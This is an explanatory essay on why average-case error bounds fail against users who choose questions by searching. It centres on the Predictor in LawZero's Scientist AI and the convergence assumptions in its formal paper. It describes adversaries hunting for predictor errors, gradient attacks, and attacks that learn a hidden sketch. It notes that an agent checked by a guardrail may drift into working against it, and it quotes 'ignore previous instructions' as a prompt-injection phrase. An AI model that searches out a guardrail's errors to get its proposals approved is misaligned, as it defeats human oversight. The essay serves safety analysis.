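# Average-case error bounds and questions chosen by an optimizing user

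## A predictor trained on sampled questions

An average-case error bound limits a predictor's average error over a stated distribution of questions. Machine learning produces such guarantees almost by default, because developers usually train a neural network on questions sampled from some distribution and then check its accuracy on fresh samples from the same one. A worst-case bound is much stronger because it limits the error on every question anyone could ask. The difference hardly matters when questions don't depend on the network's answers, but it matters a good deal when the person asking has picked the question out of many because its answer looked attractive or wrong.

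The issue affects proposals for safe AI built around a system that predicts and never acts. One is Scientist AI, designed by Yoshua Bengio, a 2018 Turing Award winner, and now developed by his nonprofit LawZero. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

### What the Predictor returns

The core of Scientist AI is the Predictor, written Q, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. A statement can come with a context, such as a weather report or a set of experimental conditions, and then the output is Q(y | x), the probability of statement y given context x. The pair (x, y) is a query. *The Scientist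 AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, lists questions they would like to ask, such as whether a drug will treat a lung disease, whether a spacecraft will reach orbit, and whether running a piece of source code poses a security risk.

A language model also computes probabilities, but it estimates which words come next, so a sentence scores highly if people are likely to write it, whether or not it is true. LawZero's designers want the Predictor's probabilities to track truth, so they plan to relabel the training data. They would label measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something. The sentence "The Earth is flat" would then count as evidence about the people who write it, and the Predictor would have to infer the Earth's shape from all the data together.

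### The posterior as the right answer

Nobody knows whether it will rain in Montreal on that day, so training needs another standard for a correct output. That standard is the posterior P_n, the probabilities that exact Bayesian reasoning would give from a fixed prior and a fixed dataset of n observations.

The prior is a set of weights on theories of how the world works, assigned before looking at the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose weights that favour short theories. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. After seeing the data, a Bayesian reasoner multiplies each theory's prior weight by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observations under that theory, then divides by the total so that the weights sum to one. To answer a query, the reasoner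 averages the theories' predictions using these posterior weights.

For example, suppose there are only two candidate theories of Montreal's climate, they fit the past records equally well, and the second takes two more bits to write down. The second then has a quarter of the first one's weight, so the posterior weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the chance of rain on New Year's Day is 4% under the first theory and 9% under the second, the posterior answer is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.05. Anyone with the same prior and data who completes the calculation gets the same number. In this sense the query has exactly one correct answer, even though the weather remains uncertain.

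The posterior can still be wrong about the world, since a bad prior or thin data would mislead even a flawless reasoner. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the class of models and the data, and not on what those answers might bring about. An honest Predictor can therefore have two separate errors. The first is the distance from the posterior to the truth, which better data reduce. The second is the distance from the Predictor to the posterior, called the approximation gap, |Q(y | x) − P_n(y | x)|, which computation alone can in principle close. A user who picks questions cleverly can exploit either error, but LawZero's claims about accuracy and goals concern the approximation gap.

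### Why a network has to stand in for the posterior

With two theories the posterior takes one line of arithmetic. With a realistic number of theories and unknown facts, nobody can compute it. Bengio and colleagues explain the difficulty with a wet lawn. It is fairly easy to say how probable wet grass is, given rain. The reverse question, how probable rain is given wet grass, requires going through everything else that could have wet the grass, such as snow, sleet or a sprinkler that somebody left on, in all their combinations. In symbols,

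P_n(y | x) = Σ_z P_n(z | x) · P_n(y | x, z),

where z runs over every way of filling in the facts that the query leaves unstated. Thirty unstated yes-or-no facts give about a billion terms. Three hundred give roughly 10^90, more than the usual estimates for the number of atoms in the observable universe. The sum over theories comes on top of that.

Knowing how the world works does not remove the problem. The same 2025 paper compares this situation to the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page of code. The rules determine perfect play, but no computer can work it out, and the strongest programs approximate it with large neural networks.

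Statisticians have long estimated such sums by random sampling, for instance with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the possible explanations and spends more time on the probable ones. This method can be slow, can miss whole groups of good explanations, and has to start again with each new query. In amortized inference, developers instead train a single network in advance to give approximate answers to many inference problems. Each answer then takes only one pass through the network. They hope the network will also generalize to lawns that never came up in training.

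A network can learn to match the posterior weights of theories even though nobody can compute those weights, which would require dividing by a total over all theories. The prior times the likelihood of a particular theory can often be computed, and it equals the posterior weight up to a constant that all theories share. A training objective can therefore penalize the network when the ratio of its weights for two theories differs from the ratio of these products. Bengio and colleagues want to build on generative flow networks, a family of methods that works along these lines. They noted in 2025 that researchers had tried such methods only on small theories in narrow domains, and that scaling them up remained to be shown.

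The design also has a slower mode, in which a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes a few relevant unstated facts. The Predictor estimates their probabilities, and the system averages over them, which amounts to taking a small random sample of the sum above. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that, by the law of total probability, a perfect Predictor's quick answer would equal the averaged one. The slower mode should narrow the approximation gap, but its output is still an approximation, and the formal paper uses Q for the output of either mode.

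### Accuracy over a distribution

A network has to learn from some particular queries. The training-query distribution, written π, determines which ones: it gives each query a probability of turning up in training. At each step the training program draws a batch of queries from π, computes a loss for every answer (a number that grows with the answer's disagreement with its target), and nudges the network's parameters so that the average loss falls. Bengio and colleagues write the overall objective as

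J(Q) = E_{(x,y)∼π} [ J_{(x,y)}(Q) ],

the expected loss on a single query drawn from π.

Training improves the predictor only by lowering this average. A query that π draws once in ten million contributes a ten-millionth of its loss to the total, so training does little to correct even a serious mistake on it. In the Scientist AI proposal, much of the training material is synthetic, generated from the system's own model of the world, so the designers can make rare but important situations more common in training than in life. The formal paper requires π to give at least a minimum share of its weight to queries about harm. This raises the priority of those queries as a group, but a rare query within the group still contributes little to the group's average.

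The deployment-query distribution, written λ, describes the queries that users put to the Predictor once it is in use. It need not resemble π. For example, a network might be trained mostly on questions about ordinary weather and then be asked a series of questions about floods. Researchers have long studied this mismatch as distribution shift, usually assuming that the world has changed between training and use. Here, the user's choice of questions can cause the mismatch even if the world stays the same.

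### What the Scientist AI papers propose

The February 2025 proposal would use Scientist AI to help scientists with their research, to serve as a guardrail that blocks actions proposed by less trustworthy AI systems when the predicted risk of harm is too high, and to help researchers build more capable AI safely. The formal paper, which LawZero released in July 2026, covers only the Predictor and argues, under stated assumptions, that its training will make it accurate and is very unlikely to make it dangerous. Nobody has built the full system yet. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

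The approximation gap matters because of the safety claim made for the Predictor. Bengio told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". The argument is that pursuing a goal requires some freedom to choose, and a Predictor with one correct answer per query has none. If the correct answer is 0.05, answering 0.02 to influence the reader is an error, and training pushes against errors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release for the formal paper, adds that training never rewards the system for the real-world consequences of its answers.

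At the ideal endpoint of training, the claim about freedom is nearly a tautology. The formal paper requires an objective that equals zero for the posterior and is positive for every other Predictor, so a network with zero loss would have no freedom to slant its answers. Real networks don't reach zero loss. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the trained network "will not be a global optimum" and includes the remaining errors in its research plan. An actual Predictor therefore has a small average loss, but the average does not show how the errors are distributed across queries. The Predictor's usefulness and innocence both depend partly on that distribution and on who searches for the errors.

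### Who picks the question

A query can reach the Predictor in three ways, and rain in Montreal will do as an example for all of them.

A woman with a ticket for a flight out of Montreal on 1 January 2030 asks whether it will rain that day. She is a random user because the date came from her ticket, and the Predictor's answers played no part in choosing it. If many people ask this way, and their questions are distributed roughly like the training questions, the average error describes what they get as a group, though any one of them may get a worse answer.

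A couple who want to marry outdoors ask the Predictor for the chance of rain on each of the 92 days of June, July and August, and book the day with the lowest number. They are acting as a planner, meaning a user or program that picks the option with the highest predicted value, which here is the chance of staying dry. They aren't looking for the Predictor's mistakes, but a day can top their list either because it really is likely to be dry or because the Predictor has underestimated its chance of rain, and they can't tell which from the list. Bengio and colleagues describe this hazard in a related setting, where a program searches for good strategies inside an overconfident learned model and finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model.

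The third case is a man who has kept rainfall records for decades and finds a company that sells rain insurance at prices taken straight from the Predictor. He compares the prices with his records and buys cover only for the dates on which the Predictor's errors seem to favour him most. He is an adversary, meaning a user or program that searches for queries on which the Predictor is wrong. Attackers do something similar to current AI systems when they repeatedly adjust a prompt until the system gives a harmful response. The formal paper does not cover adversarial queries.

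The traveller's query is drawn from a distribution that does not depend on Q. The couple choose the query with the highest predicted value, which is computed from Q. The man with the notebooks tries to maximize the gap |Q − P_n|, though he can observe it only through his own records. Once planners or adversaries are among the users, λ also depends on Q, so retraining the Predictor changes which questions people ask it.

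The proposed uses of Scientist AI mostly resemble the couple's case. A chemist with a trustworthy Predictor would probably use it to score thousands of candidate drugs, then synthesize the ones that score best. The 2025 proposal builds this kind of selection into the system by training a network to design experiments that a second network rates as most informative. A guardrail has to check proposals from an agent that may have searched for whatever gets approved, and such an agent can gradually go from planning to working against the guardrail without anyone intending it.

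Developers can measure and report the average error over π, and can usually lower it with more computing power. What does that average guarantee to a planner, or to anyone who must rely on the Predictor while an adversary chooses the questions?

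## What a bound on average error says about one chosen question

Suppose the Predictor's forecasts for the couple's 92 summer days are off by one percentage point on average. That average is the same whether every forecast is off by one point or 91 are exact and one is off by 92 points. In the second case, a day with a 95% chance of rain could be listed at 3%. A traveller whose ticket falls on a random summer day can expect an error of one point in both cases. But the couple are looking for the lowest number in the list, so in the second case they will probably book the day with a 95% chance of rain.

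### From the average to a single query

The same arithmetic works for any set of queries. To keep the formulas short, let x stand for a whole query, context included, and let e(x) be the approximation gap on it, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose developers have established that the average gap over the training-query distribution π is at most some small number ε:

E_π[e] = Σ_x π(x) · e(x) ≤ ε.

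To see how many queries can be badly wrong, let S be the probability that π draws a query with a gap above δ. Those queries alone contribute at least δ · S to the average, so δ · S cannot exceed ε, and

S ≤ ε/δ.

By Markov's inequality, if the average gap over queries drawn from π is at most ε = 0.001, then at most 1% of queries drawn from π have a gap above 0.1, and at most 0.2% have a gap above 0.5. These percentages are shares of π's probability, not of the possible queries. If π concentrates on a small set of common queries, the remaining 0.2% can include almost all possible queries.

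For one particular query, the other terms in the sum can't be negative, so π(x) · e(x) ≤ ε and

e(x) ≤ ε/π(x).

With the same ε, the gap on a query that makes up a tenth of training is at most 0.01. But no gap can exceed 1, so the inequality gives no information about a query with π(x) ≤ ε. Because probabilities sum to one, fewer than 1/ε queries can have π(x) above ε. An average gap of 0.001 therefore gives a useful bound for fewer than a thousand individual queries, however many the Predictor can answer.

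### The number of possible queries

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20 possible 20-token questions, or about 10^94. Bengio and colleagues limit the token length of the Predictor's queries, but still describe the number of queries as "typically astronomically large".

Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, so the figure overstates the problem. Suppose instead that only ten tokens at each position would continue the question sensibly, which leaves 10^20 questions. If π spread its probability evenly over them, a training run of a trillion queries would include at most one in a hundred million. An average gap of one in a million would be an extremely good result, but 10^14 questions could still have the largest possible error. To rule out a gap above 0.1 on every question using the average alone,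 developers would have to get ε down to 10^-21.

A network that gives good answers about Montreal in May and July probably gives a good one about June, because the same parameters produce all three. The average-case bound looks so weak because it doesn't take this generalization into account. A stronger guarantee requires some assumption about how the answers relate to each other.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) worked out one such case in *A Practical Theory of Generalization in Selectivity Learning*. Their networks estimate what fraction of a database's rows a search will return, which database software uses to plan the search. Training can cover only a tiny subset of the possible searches. They proved that an average error of ε on the training distribution implies an average error of order √ε on a different one, provided that the estimates are additive and the two distributions meet some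 further conditions. Estimates are additive if the estimate for a range of values equals the sum of the estimates for its two halves. Wu and colleagues built a network that is additive by design, although it was hard to train for relative error, a common measure in their field. Their bound is still an average over the new distribution, so it doesn't show how wrong the estimate for a single chosen search can be.

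### When users ask a different mix of questions

Most users fall somewhere between a random draw from π and a single hand-picked query. Their questions follow the deployment-query distribution λ, which overlaps with π but has different proportions. The density ratio λ(x)/π(x) measures how many times more likely a query is in deployment than in training. If it never exceeds some number C, then

E_λ[e] = Σ_x λ(x) · e(x) = Σ_x π(x) · [λ(x)/π(x)] · e(x) ≤ C · Σ_x π(x) · e(x) ≤ Cε.

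The second step only multiplies and divides by π(x), so π has to give some probability to every query that users ask.

For example, suppose questions about floods make up 2% of training and 60% of deployment, with the same mix of flood questions in both. The density ratio is 30 for floods and below 1 for everything else, so C is 30. An average gap of 0.001 in training then guarantees an average gap of at most 0.03 in deployment. This is the best possible bound without more information, because a Predictor that is exact on everything except floods can have an average gap of 0.001/0.02 = 0.05 on floods, which gives 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 in deployment. If a user asks only one question x, the density ratio at x is 1/π(x), and the bound is again ε/π(x). Bengio and colleagues avoid converting from π to λ by assuming that the error vanishes over λ itself.

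The largest density ratio gives a pessimistic bound when only a few queries reach it. Developers who know that the average squared gap over π is at most ε² can use the average density ratio over deployment instead. Calling that average A, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_λ[e] ≤ √A · ε.

A cleverer selection method doesn't remove this dependence. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a language model that proposes responses and an imperfect learned score that ranks them. The paper assumes that the score's average squared error over the model's own responses is known, and equal to ε². It proves that for any selection method there is a case, consistent with that average, in which the method falls short of a good comparison strategy by at least ¼ · √A · ε, where A is the largest average density ratio allowed to the comparison strategy. With ε = 0.01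 and A = 400, the shortfall is at least 0.05. The bound holds however much computing power the method uses, because the method still lacks information about where the errors are.

### Keeping one query out of N

These bounds also apply when a user selects from random draws. Suppose a user draws N queries from π, looks at all the Predictor's answers, and keeps one query by any rule. The user can keep x only if it came up in at least one of the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N · π(x). The density ratio of the kept query is therefore at most N, and its expected gap is at most Nε. This holds whether a planner kept the query with the best prediction or an adversary kept the one that looked most wrong, and even if they stopped early when they saw something they liked. With ε = 0.001, the expected gap is at most 0.01 for a choice among ten queries, but for a choice among a thousand the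 bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

For a planner who keeps the highest score, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution. Let F be the probability that a random draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two queries tie, the planner ends up with x with probability

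F^N − (F⁻)^N.

Factoring this difference shows that it is at most N · π(x), because F − F⁻ = π(x). A rare query at the top of the ranking comes close to that limit. Elsewhere the density ratio can stay far below N. In a toy example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the better one is selected almost every time when N is large. Its probability rises only from one half to nearly one, so its density ratio never exceeds 2. They also prove that the average logarithm of the density ratio, called the KL divergence, is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. For a thousand draws, this bound is about 5.9.

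How well this protects against rare errors depends on how many queries the user can draw. Suppose one query in a million, weighted by π, gets a badly wrong answer, and an error-seeker draws queries until one of these turns up. The chance of finding one within N draws is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^N, which is about 0.1% after a thousand draws, 63% after a million and 99.3% after five million. A program can make a million draws, though a person typing questions rarely will.

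The error-seeker in this calculation has to recognize the error on seeing it, but a planner doesn't need to. If the Predictor overrates the faulty option enough to top any list, the planner selects it whenever it appears, with the same probabilities as the error-seeker. A designer can limit the damage by deliberately fixing C, as quantilizers do by picking at random from the better options instead of taking the best.

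### Searches that do not sample

The N in these bounds is the number of random draws from π, which can differ greatly from the number of questions a user asks when searching step by step.

Suppose a plan consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, each of which raises or lowers the predicted value independently of the others. A program can start from any plan, flip one choice at a time, and keep each flip that raises the score. After 101 queries, it has found the highest-scoring of the 2^100 (about 10^30) plans. A user drawing plans uniformly at random would need about 10^30 draws for a 63% chance of finding the same one. If that plan scores highest because of an error, the program has found the error in 101 queries, and the bound for N = 101 does not apply.

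Gradient search is faster still. Anyone with access to the network's parameters can compute which small change to each part of the input would raise the output most, make all those changes at once, and repeat. Researchers have used this kind of search to make a classifier mislabel images by changing them too slightly for people to notice. Woodruff and Zhou (2026) cite these attacks in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* to explain why access to a system's internals makes an adversary more dangerous. The search may end at an input x that π would practically never produce, and then 1/π(x) is enormous.

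A user who reasons about the network can sometimes skip the search. If they learn that the training queries included almost nothing about leap days, they can simply ask about 29 February. They have drawn no samples from π, so there is no N to put into the bound. Their only guarantee is that the error on their question x is at most ε/π(x), which is too large to be useful when x is rare.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

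The program that flips one choice at a time succeeds because its questions are adaptive, meaning that each depends on the answers to earlier ones. Researchers have worked out how much adaptivity can increase error in some settings much simpler than a neural network.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) considers an analyst who has n random records from a large population. The analyst asks for population averages, such as the share of people who smoke, and wants every answer to be within τ of the true value. The obvious method is to report the sample average.

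This works very well if the analyst writes down all m questions before anyone collects the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one sample average over n records misses by more than τ is at most 2 · exp(−2nτ²). The chance that any of the m averages misses is at most m times that, so the required number of records grows only as (log m)/τ². For a 95% chance that every answer is within five percentage points, a thousand questions take about 2,100 records and a million questions take about 3,500.

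The error can be much larger when the analyst chooses questions after seeing earlier answers. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, each of n records has d attributes that are pure noise, each with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The analyst asks for the average of each attribute, then combines the attributes into one score, flipping the sign of those that averaged below zero and scaling the score to have the same spread as a single attribute. The score's true average is still zero, but its average in the sample is about 0.8 · √(d/n). With 10,000 records and 100 attributes, that is 0.08, eight times the standard error of an ordinary question. The first hundred answers were all reasonably accurate, but the last was wrong because the analyst built the question from this sample's chance fluctuations.

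A hostile analyst can cause a larger error by using a number of questions proportional to n to reconstruct nearly the whole sample, then asking what share of the population appears in the reconstruction. The sample average for that question is close to 1, while the correct answer is close to 0.

Dwork and colleagues recover much of the loss by adding random noise to the answers. The technique comes from differential privacy, a set of methods that keep any one person's record from noticeably affecting published results. If the answers hardly depend on any one record, neither do questions based on those answers. The table gives the number of records needed in each case, omitting constant factors.

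| How the analyst chooses the m questions | Method of answering | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| All before seeing the data | Sample averages | log m / τ² |
| Each after seeing earlier answers | Sample averages | proportional to m |
| Each after seeing earlier answers | Sample averages with added noise | √m · (log m)^1.5 / τ^2.5 |
| Each after seeing earlier answers | A much slower algorithm | log m · log K / τ⁴ |
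| In r batches, each after seeing earlier batches | Fresh data whenever a check detects overfitting | r · log m / τ² |

K is the number of possible records. It doubles with each added yes-or-no attribute, and the slow algorithm's running time grows in proportion to K. Adding noise makes it possible to answer roughly n² adaptive questions. Other researchers had shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can answer many more.

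### Learning a hidden sketch from its answers

A sketch is a compressed summary of a long list of numbers, used, for example, to monitor internet traffic too heavy to store. In the simplest version that Woodruff and Zhou describe, the program gives each position in the list a secret random sign, +1 or −1. It multiplies each number by its sign, adds up the results and stores only the total. The square of the total estimates the list's squared norm, which is the sum of the squares of its numbers. For the list (3, 4), the total is ±7 or ±1, so the estimate is 49 or 1. Averaged over the random choice of signs, the estimate is 25, the correct value.

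Someone who can submit lists and see the estimates can work out the signs. They first submit a list with 1 in the first and second positions and 0 everywhere else. The estimate is 4 if the two signs agree and 0 if they differ. They then repeat this with the first and third positions, the first and fourth, and so on. If the list has 1,000 positions, they learn every sign after 999 questions, except that all the signs may be reversed, which doesn't change the estimates. They then submit the signs themselves as a list. Its squared norm is 1,000, but the estimate is 1,000,000.

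Practical sketches combine many such totals, which makes them more accurate on lists fixed in advance. Hardt and Woodruff (2012) proved in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* that this doesn't protect them against questions chosen using earlier answers. Their theorem covers every linear sketch, which is any method that multiplies a list of n numbers by a hidden matrix with r rows and computes its answer from the r results. It holds even if the sketch has unlimited computing time and only has to distinguish lists with a norm of at most 1 from lists with a norm of at least B, where B can be large. Unless r is nearly as large as n, in which case the sketch hardly compresses the list, an attacker who sees only the answers can find a way to generate lists on which the sketch fails with constant probability. The attack takes at most r rounds of adaptivity, and the number of questions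 grows only polynomially in r and B.

The attack starts with random lists. An answer can depend only on the part of the list that the matrix picks up, so that part tends to be slightly bigger than usual in lists that receive the answer "large". One such list gives almost no information about the matrix, so the attacker collects many and computes the direction they have most in common, which lies almost entirely within the space spanned by the matrix's rows. The attacker then repeats the process using only lists at right angles to that direction, apart from a little added noise. Eventually they know nearly everything that the matrix can pick up. A list at right angles to every row of the matrix produces only zeros, however large its norm, so the sketch gives the same answer as it would for a list of zeros.

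Some sketches can fail after even fewer questions. CountSketch is a popular method for finding the largest entries in a list. In *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs*, Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker can break its standard form with about as many questions as the sketch stores numbers. They also designed a version that withstands about the square of that many questions, the same improvement that added noise gives for sample averages.

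The same dependence can arise without a hostile user. Woodruff and Zhou give the examples of an optimization program that calls one sketch at every step and people who refine their searches after seeing results. Adaptivity doesn't always do much damage, though. If the entries in a list can only grow, an estimate that is accurate to within a factor of two needs to change only about log n times, so the sketch's answers reveal little and designers can make it robust with little overhead.

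### What carries over to a fixed, stateless network

Bengio and colleagues define the Predictor as stateless, meaning that its output depends only on the current query. Once training ends, the gap on every query is fixed, so ε stays the same even after a billion questions from hostile users. Someone who then asks a random question has the same expected error as the first user. Adaptive questions can't create new errors in such a network. They only help a user find existing errors faster, and the user could also find those errors by trying all 10^94 queries in order.

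However, statelessness doesn't protect against that search. A sketch's matrix also stays the same between questions, which lets an attacker learn the matrix by combining many answers. A fixed network also repeats its mistakes, so a user who finds a bad query can share it with everyone else.

The distinction between questions fixed in advance and questions chosen later applies to networks without change. Suppose a developer could show that, for any query written down before training, a random training run will probably produce a network that answers it well. Training runs differ in their starting parameters and in the batches they draw, so their rare errors may occur on different queries. Users ask their questions after the run has finished, when they can search for queries this network gets wrong. A guarantee for each query separately doesn't cover queries found this way, so users need one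 that holds for all queries at once.

Adaptivity can also distort the developers' own estimate of ε. If they repeatedly adjust the network and keep whichever version scores best on the same test queries, they can overfit to those queries, as an adaptive analyst can. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Kaggle, which runs prediction contests. Entrants can submit many models and see each one's score on a fixed test set, and the final evaluation on unused data frequently shows that they have overfitted to the test set.

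These theorems are evidence that answers alone can lead a user to errors quickly, if the errors exist, but neither their rates nor their impossibility result carries over to a neural network. In the theorems, n is the number of records and r is the number of rows in a matrix. A neural network is not linear, and nobody can calculate from its parameter count how many questions it will answer before a user finds an error. The impossibility result holds because a matrix that compresses must map some large lists to zero, so every linear sketch has errors for an attacker to find. The Predictor only has to match one particular posterior, and nothing in these theorems prevents a network from matching it closely on every query.

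An adversary also has more trouble detecting errors in the Predictor than in a sketch. Someone who submits a list to a sketch knows the list's norm and can immediately see that an estimate is wrong, but nobody can compute the posterior. The man with the rainfall records can compare the Predictor's answers with an independent source, and others can look for contradictions. If the Predictor gives a probability of 0.3 for rain and 0.5 for no rain on the same day, the two add up to 0.8 instead of 1, so at least one of them is off by 0.1 or more.

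## What the Scientist AI papers guarantee about accuracy

The argument that the Predictor will come to match the posterior depends on a few numbered statements in Bengio and colleagues' formal paper. These statements describe what happens as training continues indefinitely. Some cover most queries, and others cover each query separately. Ruling out errors that a user could find by searching requires a guarantee for all queries at once.

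### Confident errors become rare

One of the main worries in the formal paper is a confident falsehood, such as a forecast that puts the chance of a disaster near zero when the evidence doesn't justify it. In Definition 4.2, Bengio and colleagues choose a level ρ and say that an answer fails the test of epistemic caution if either

Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 while P_n(y | x) < 1 − ρ, or

Q(y | x) < ρ/2 while P_n(y | x) > ρ.

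With ρ = 0.1, a 3% forecast of rain fails if the posterior gives 12%, because 3% is below 5% and 12% is above 10%, but it passes if the posterior gives 8%. A 6% forecast passes even if the posterior gives 60%, because 6% doesn't count as confident at this level. A Predictor can therefore be epistemically cautious and still make large errors.

The definition then weights failures by how often users encounter them. Let λ_n be the distribution of queries that a Predictor trained on n observations receives in deployment, and let Q_t be that Predictor after t training steps. The Predictor is epistemically cautious at level ρ if the probability that a query drawn from λ_n is a failure for Q_t tends to zero as t grows.

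The reason to expect this is Assumption 4.13. It states that there are tolerances δ_t, shrinking to zero, for which

λ_n{ (x, y) : |Q_t(y | x) − P_n(y | x)| > δ_t } → 0 as t → ∞.

The share of users' queries with an approximation gap above the tolerance approaches zero, even as the tolerance shrinks. Mathematicians call this convergence in probability.

By Proposition 4.14, the Predictor is epistemically cautious. In the proof, every failure has a gap above ρ/2, because a number above 1 − ρ/2 and a number below 1 − ρ are more than ρ/2 apart, and the same holds at the other end of the scale. Once δ_t falls below ρ/2, every failure therefore has a gap above δ_t. By the assumption, the probability of drawing a query with such a gap tends to zero.

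The proof is correct, but its conclusion adds little to its assumption that the gap vanishes on users' queries. Anyone who doubts that assumption has no new reason to believe that confident errors will vanish. Bengio and colleagues list epistemic caution as a premise when they conclude that the Predictor is accurate. That conclusion also requires the Predictor to interpret statements as their writers intended.

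The proposition gives no rate. If one query in a million still got a confidently wrong answer after very long training, users who ask a billion questions a day would receive about a thousand such answers daily. In Remark 4.15, Bengio and colleagues call their guarantee "distributional" and accept that, after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare these queries to experiments in which a well-established scientific theory fails under conditions nobody had tested. The comparison is apt but not very reassuring, because physicists build accelerators to reach such conditions precisely because the theory is untested there. An experimenter may likewise start with a query that would almost never come up by chance.

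### Each query is eventually right

Proposition 4.16 concerns individual queries. The formal paper requires a training loss that is zero only for the posterior. As that loss tends to zero, the answer to each query must also tend to the posterior's answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that, given enough computation, Q therefore approaches P_n on every query. With enough informative data, P_n approaches the posterior that unlimited data would produce. If users then sort statements into true, false and unknown by the Predictor's probabilities, their error rate approaches the one they would get from that ideal posterior.

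The proposition covers only statements whose truth follows from the observed data, such as a theorem or the output of a program. As Bengio and colleagues point out, most statements aren't like that, including "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". They get around this by asking about the posterior itself. "Given these data, the posterior probability of rain is below 0.1" is a mathematical statement whose truth doesn't depend on whether it rains, so the proposition applies to it. But the same network has to answer this question too, and if it lacks the computing power to settle it, its answer will be a probability between 0 and 1.

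The weak step in the proof is "given enough computation". The requirement describes the objective but doesn't guarantee that training brings the loss close to zero. The network may be too small, or training may settle on a poor solution that no small change improves. In the formal paper, Bengio and colleagues explain that "approaches P_n" always means to within an error that depends on the computing budget, and they leave measuring that error to future work.

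### An error that stays one step ahead

A made-up example shows that these limits can be of little use to a user who searches among questions. In the example, the possible questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and users ask question k with probability 1/2^k. After t steps of training, the network is completely wrong on question t and exactly right on all the others.

The average error is 1/1,024 after ten steps and less than one in a million after twenty. It tends to zero, and so does the chance that a user encounters an error. Each question is also eventually answered correctly. Question 7, for instance, gets a wrong answer at step 7 and perfect answers at every later step. But at every step some question has the largest possible error, and anyone who knows t can ask it.

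| Kind of convergence | What tends to zero | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| In probability | The chance that a randomly drawn question has a gap above a given tolerance | Holds |
| Pointwise | The gap on each question, taken separately | Holds |
| Uniform | The largest gap on any question | Fails |

Under pointwise convergence, the error on each question eventually stays below any given tolerance, but how long this takes can vary by question. Uniform convergence requires a single time by which this holds for all questions. If the questions come from a fixed distribution, pointwise convergence implies convergence in probability. Assumption 4.13 would therefore follow from the first step of Proposition 4.16 for any users whose questions don't depend on the network.

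The Predictor has one advantage over the example. Its queries have a maximum length and their tokens come from a finite vocabulary, so there are only finitely many of them. If training does drive the loss to zero, each query has a step after which the gap stays below 0.1, and after the latest of these steps the gap is below 0.1 for every query. Even a user who searches for errors will then find none larger than that. The same argument works for any other threshold, so pointwise convergence over a finite set of queries is also uniform.

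"Eventually" could be a very long time. If the example has 10^20 questions, the number of sensible 20-token questions in the earlier calculation, the largest error stays at its maximum for 10^20 steps, even though the average error appears to be zero after fifty.

Developers could instead try to lower the average gap until it rules out a gap above 0.1 on any question. By the earlier calculation, the average would have to fall to 10^-21. If each hundredfold increase in computing power cut the average gap tenfold (an invented rate), a developer with an average gap of 10^-6 would need 10^30 times as much computing power. A network that generalizes well could stop making large errors with far less. But neither Scientist AI paper states a rate, so nobody can work out how much computing power would make the largest gap small.

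The same uncertainty affects a fallback safety argument in the formal paper's appendix. Bengio and colleagues argue there that as the Predictor approaches the posterior, a guardrail built on it becomes as safe as one that uses the exact posterior. A developer can't tell from this argument how close a particular Predictor is to the posterior.

### Which users Assumption 4.13 covers

Bengio and colleagues define λ_n as the distribution of valid queries that users select at run time, after training on n observations. It is indexed by the amount of data but not by the stage of training. This fits the traveller with a plane ticket, who would ask about the same date whatever network she was using. But a user who searches for errors responds to the current network, so his questions change during training.

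In the example with numbered questions, a user who knows t asks question 50 at step 50. If the fixed distribution λ describes what he asks at that step, all its weight is on question 50. The network answers question 50 perfectly from step 51 onward, so Assumption 4.13 holds for this λ. It also holds if λ describes what he asks at any other step. The user still gets the worst possible answer every time, because by step 51 he has moved on to question 51.

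The obvious repair is to let the distribution change with the network. If λ_t represents a user who always asks the question on which Q_t is most wrong, Assumption 4.13 amounts to uniform convergence, meaning that the largest gap over all queries tends to zero. This version covers adversaries, but it assumes what a sceptic about average-case guarantees wants proved. Uniform convergence would follow from pointwise convergence on a finite family of queries, but again only in the limit and at no known rate.

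Bengio and colleagues probably have the fixed distribution in mind, since their formal paper excludes adversarial queries. It also excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a system will read, and corrections for finite data and computing power. Bengio and colleagues do give reasons to expect some robustness. The Predictor's input represents untrusted text as something that somebody wrote, so "ignore previous instructions" appears as a quotation. LawZero also expects the familiar tricks for getting around a language model's safety training to work less well on the Predictor, but says this needs more study. These arguments are plausible for attackers who try to give the system orders, but the man with the rainfall records only asks ordinary questions about dates on which the Predictor happens to be wrong.

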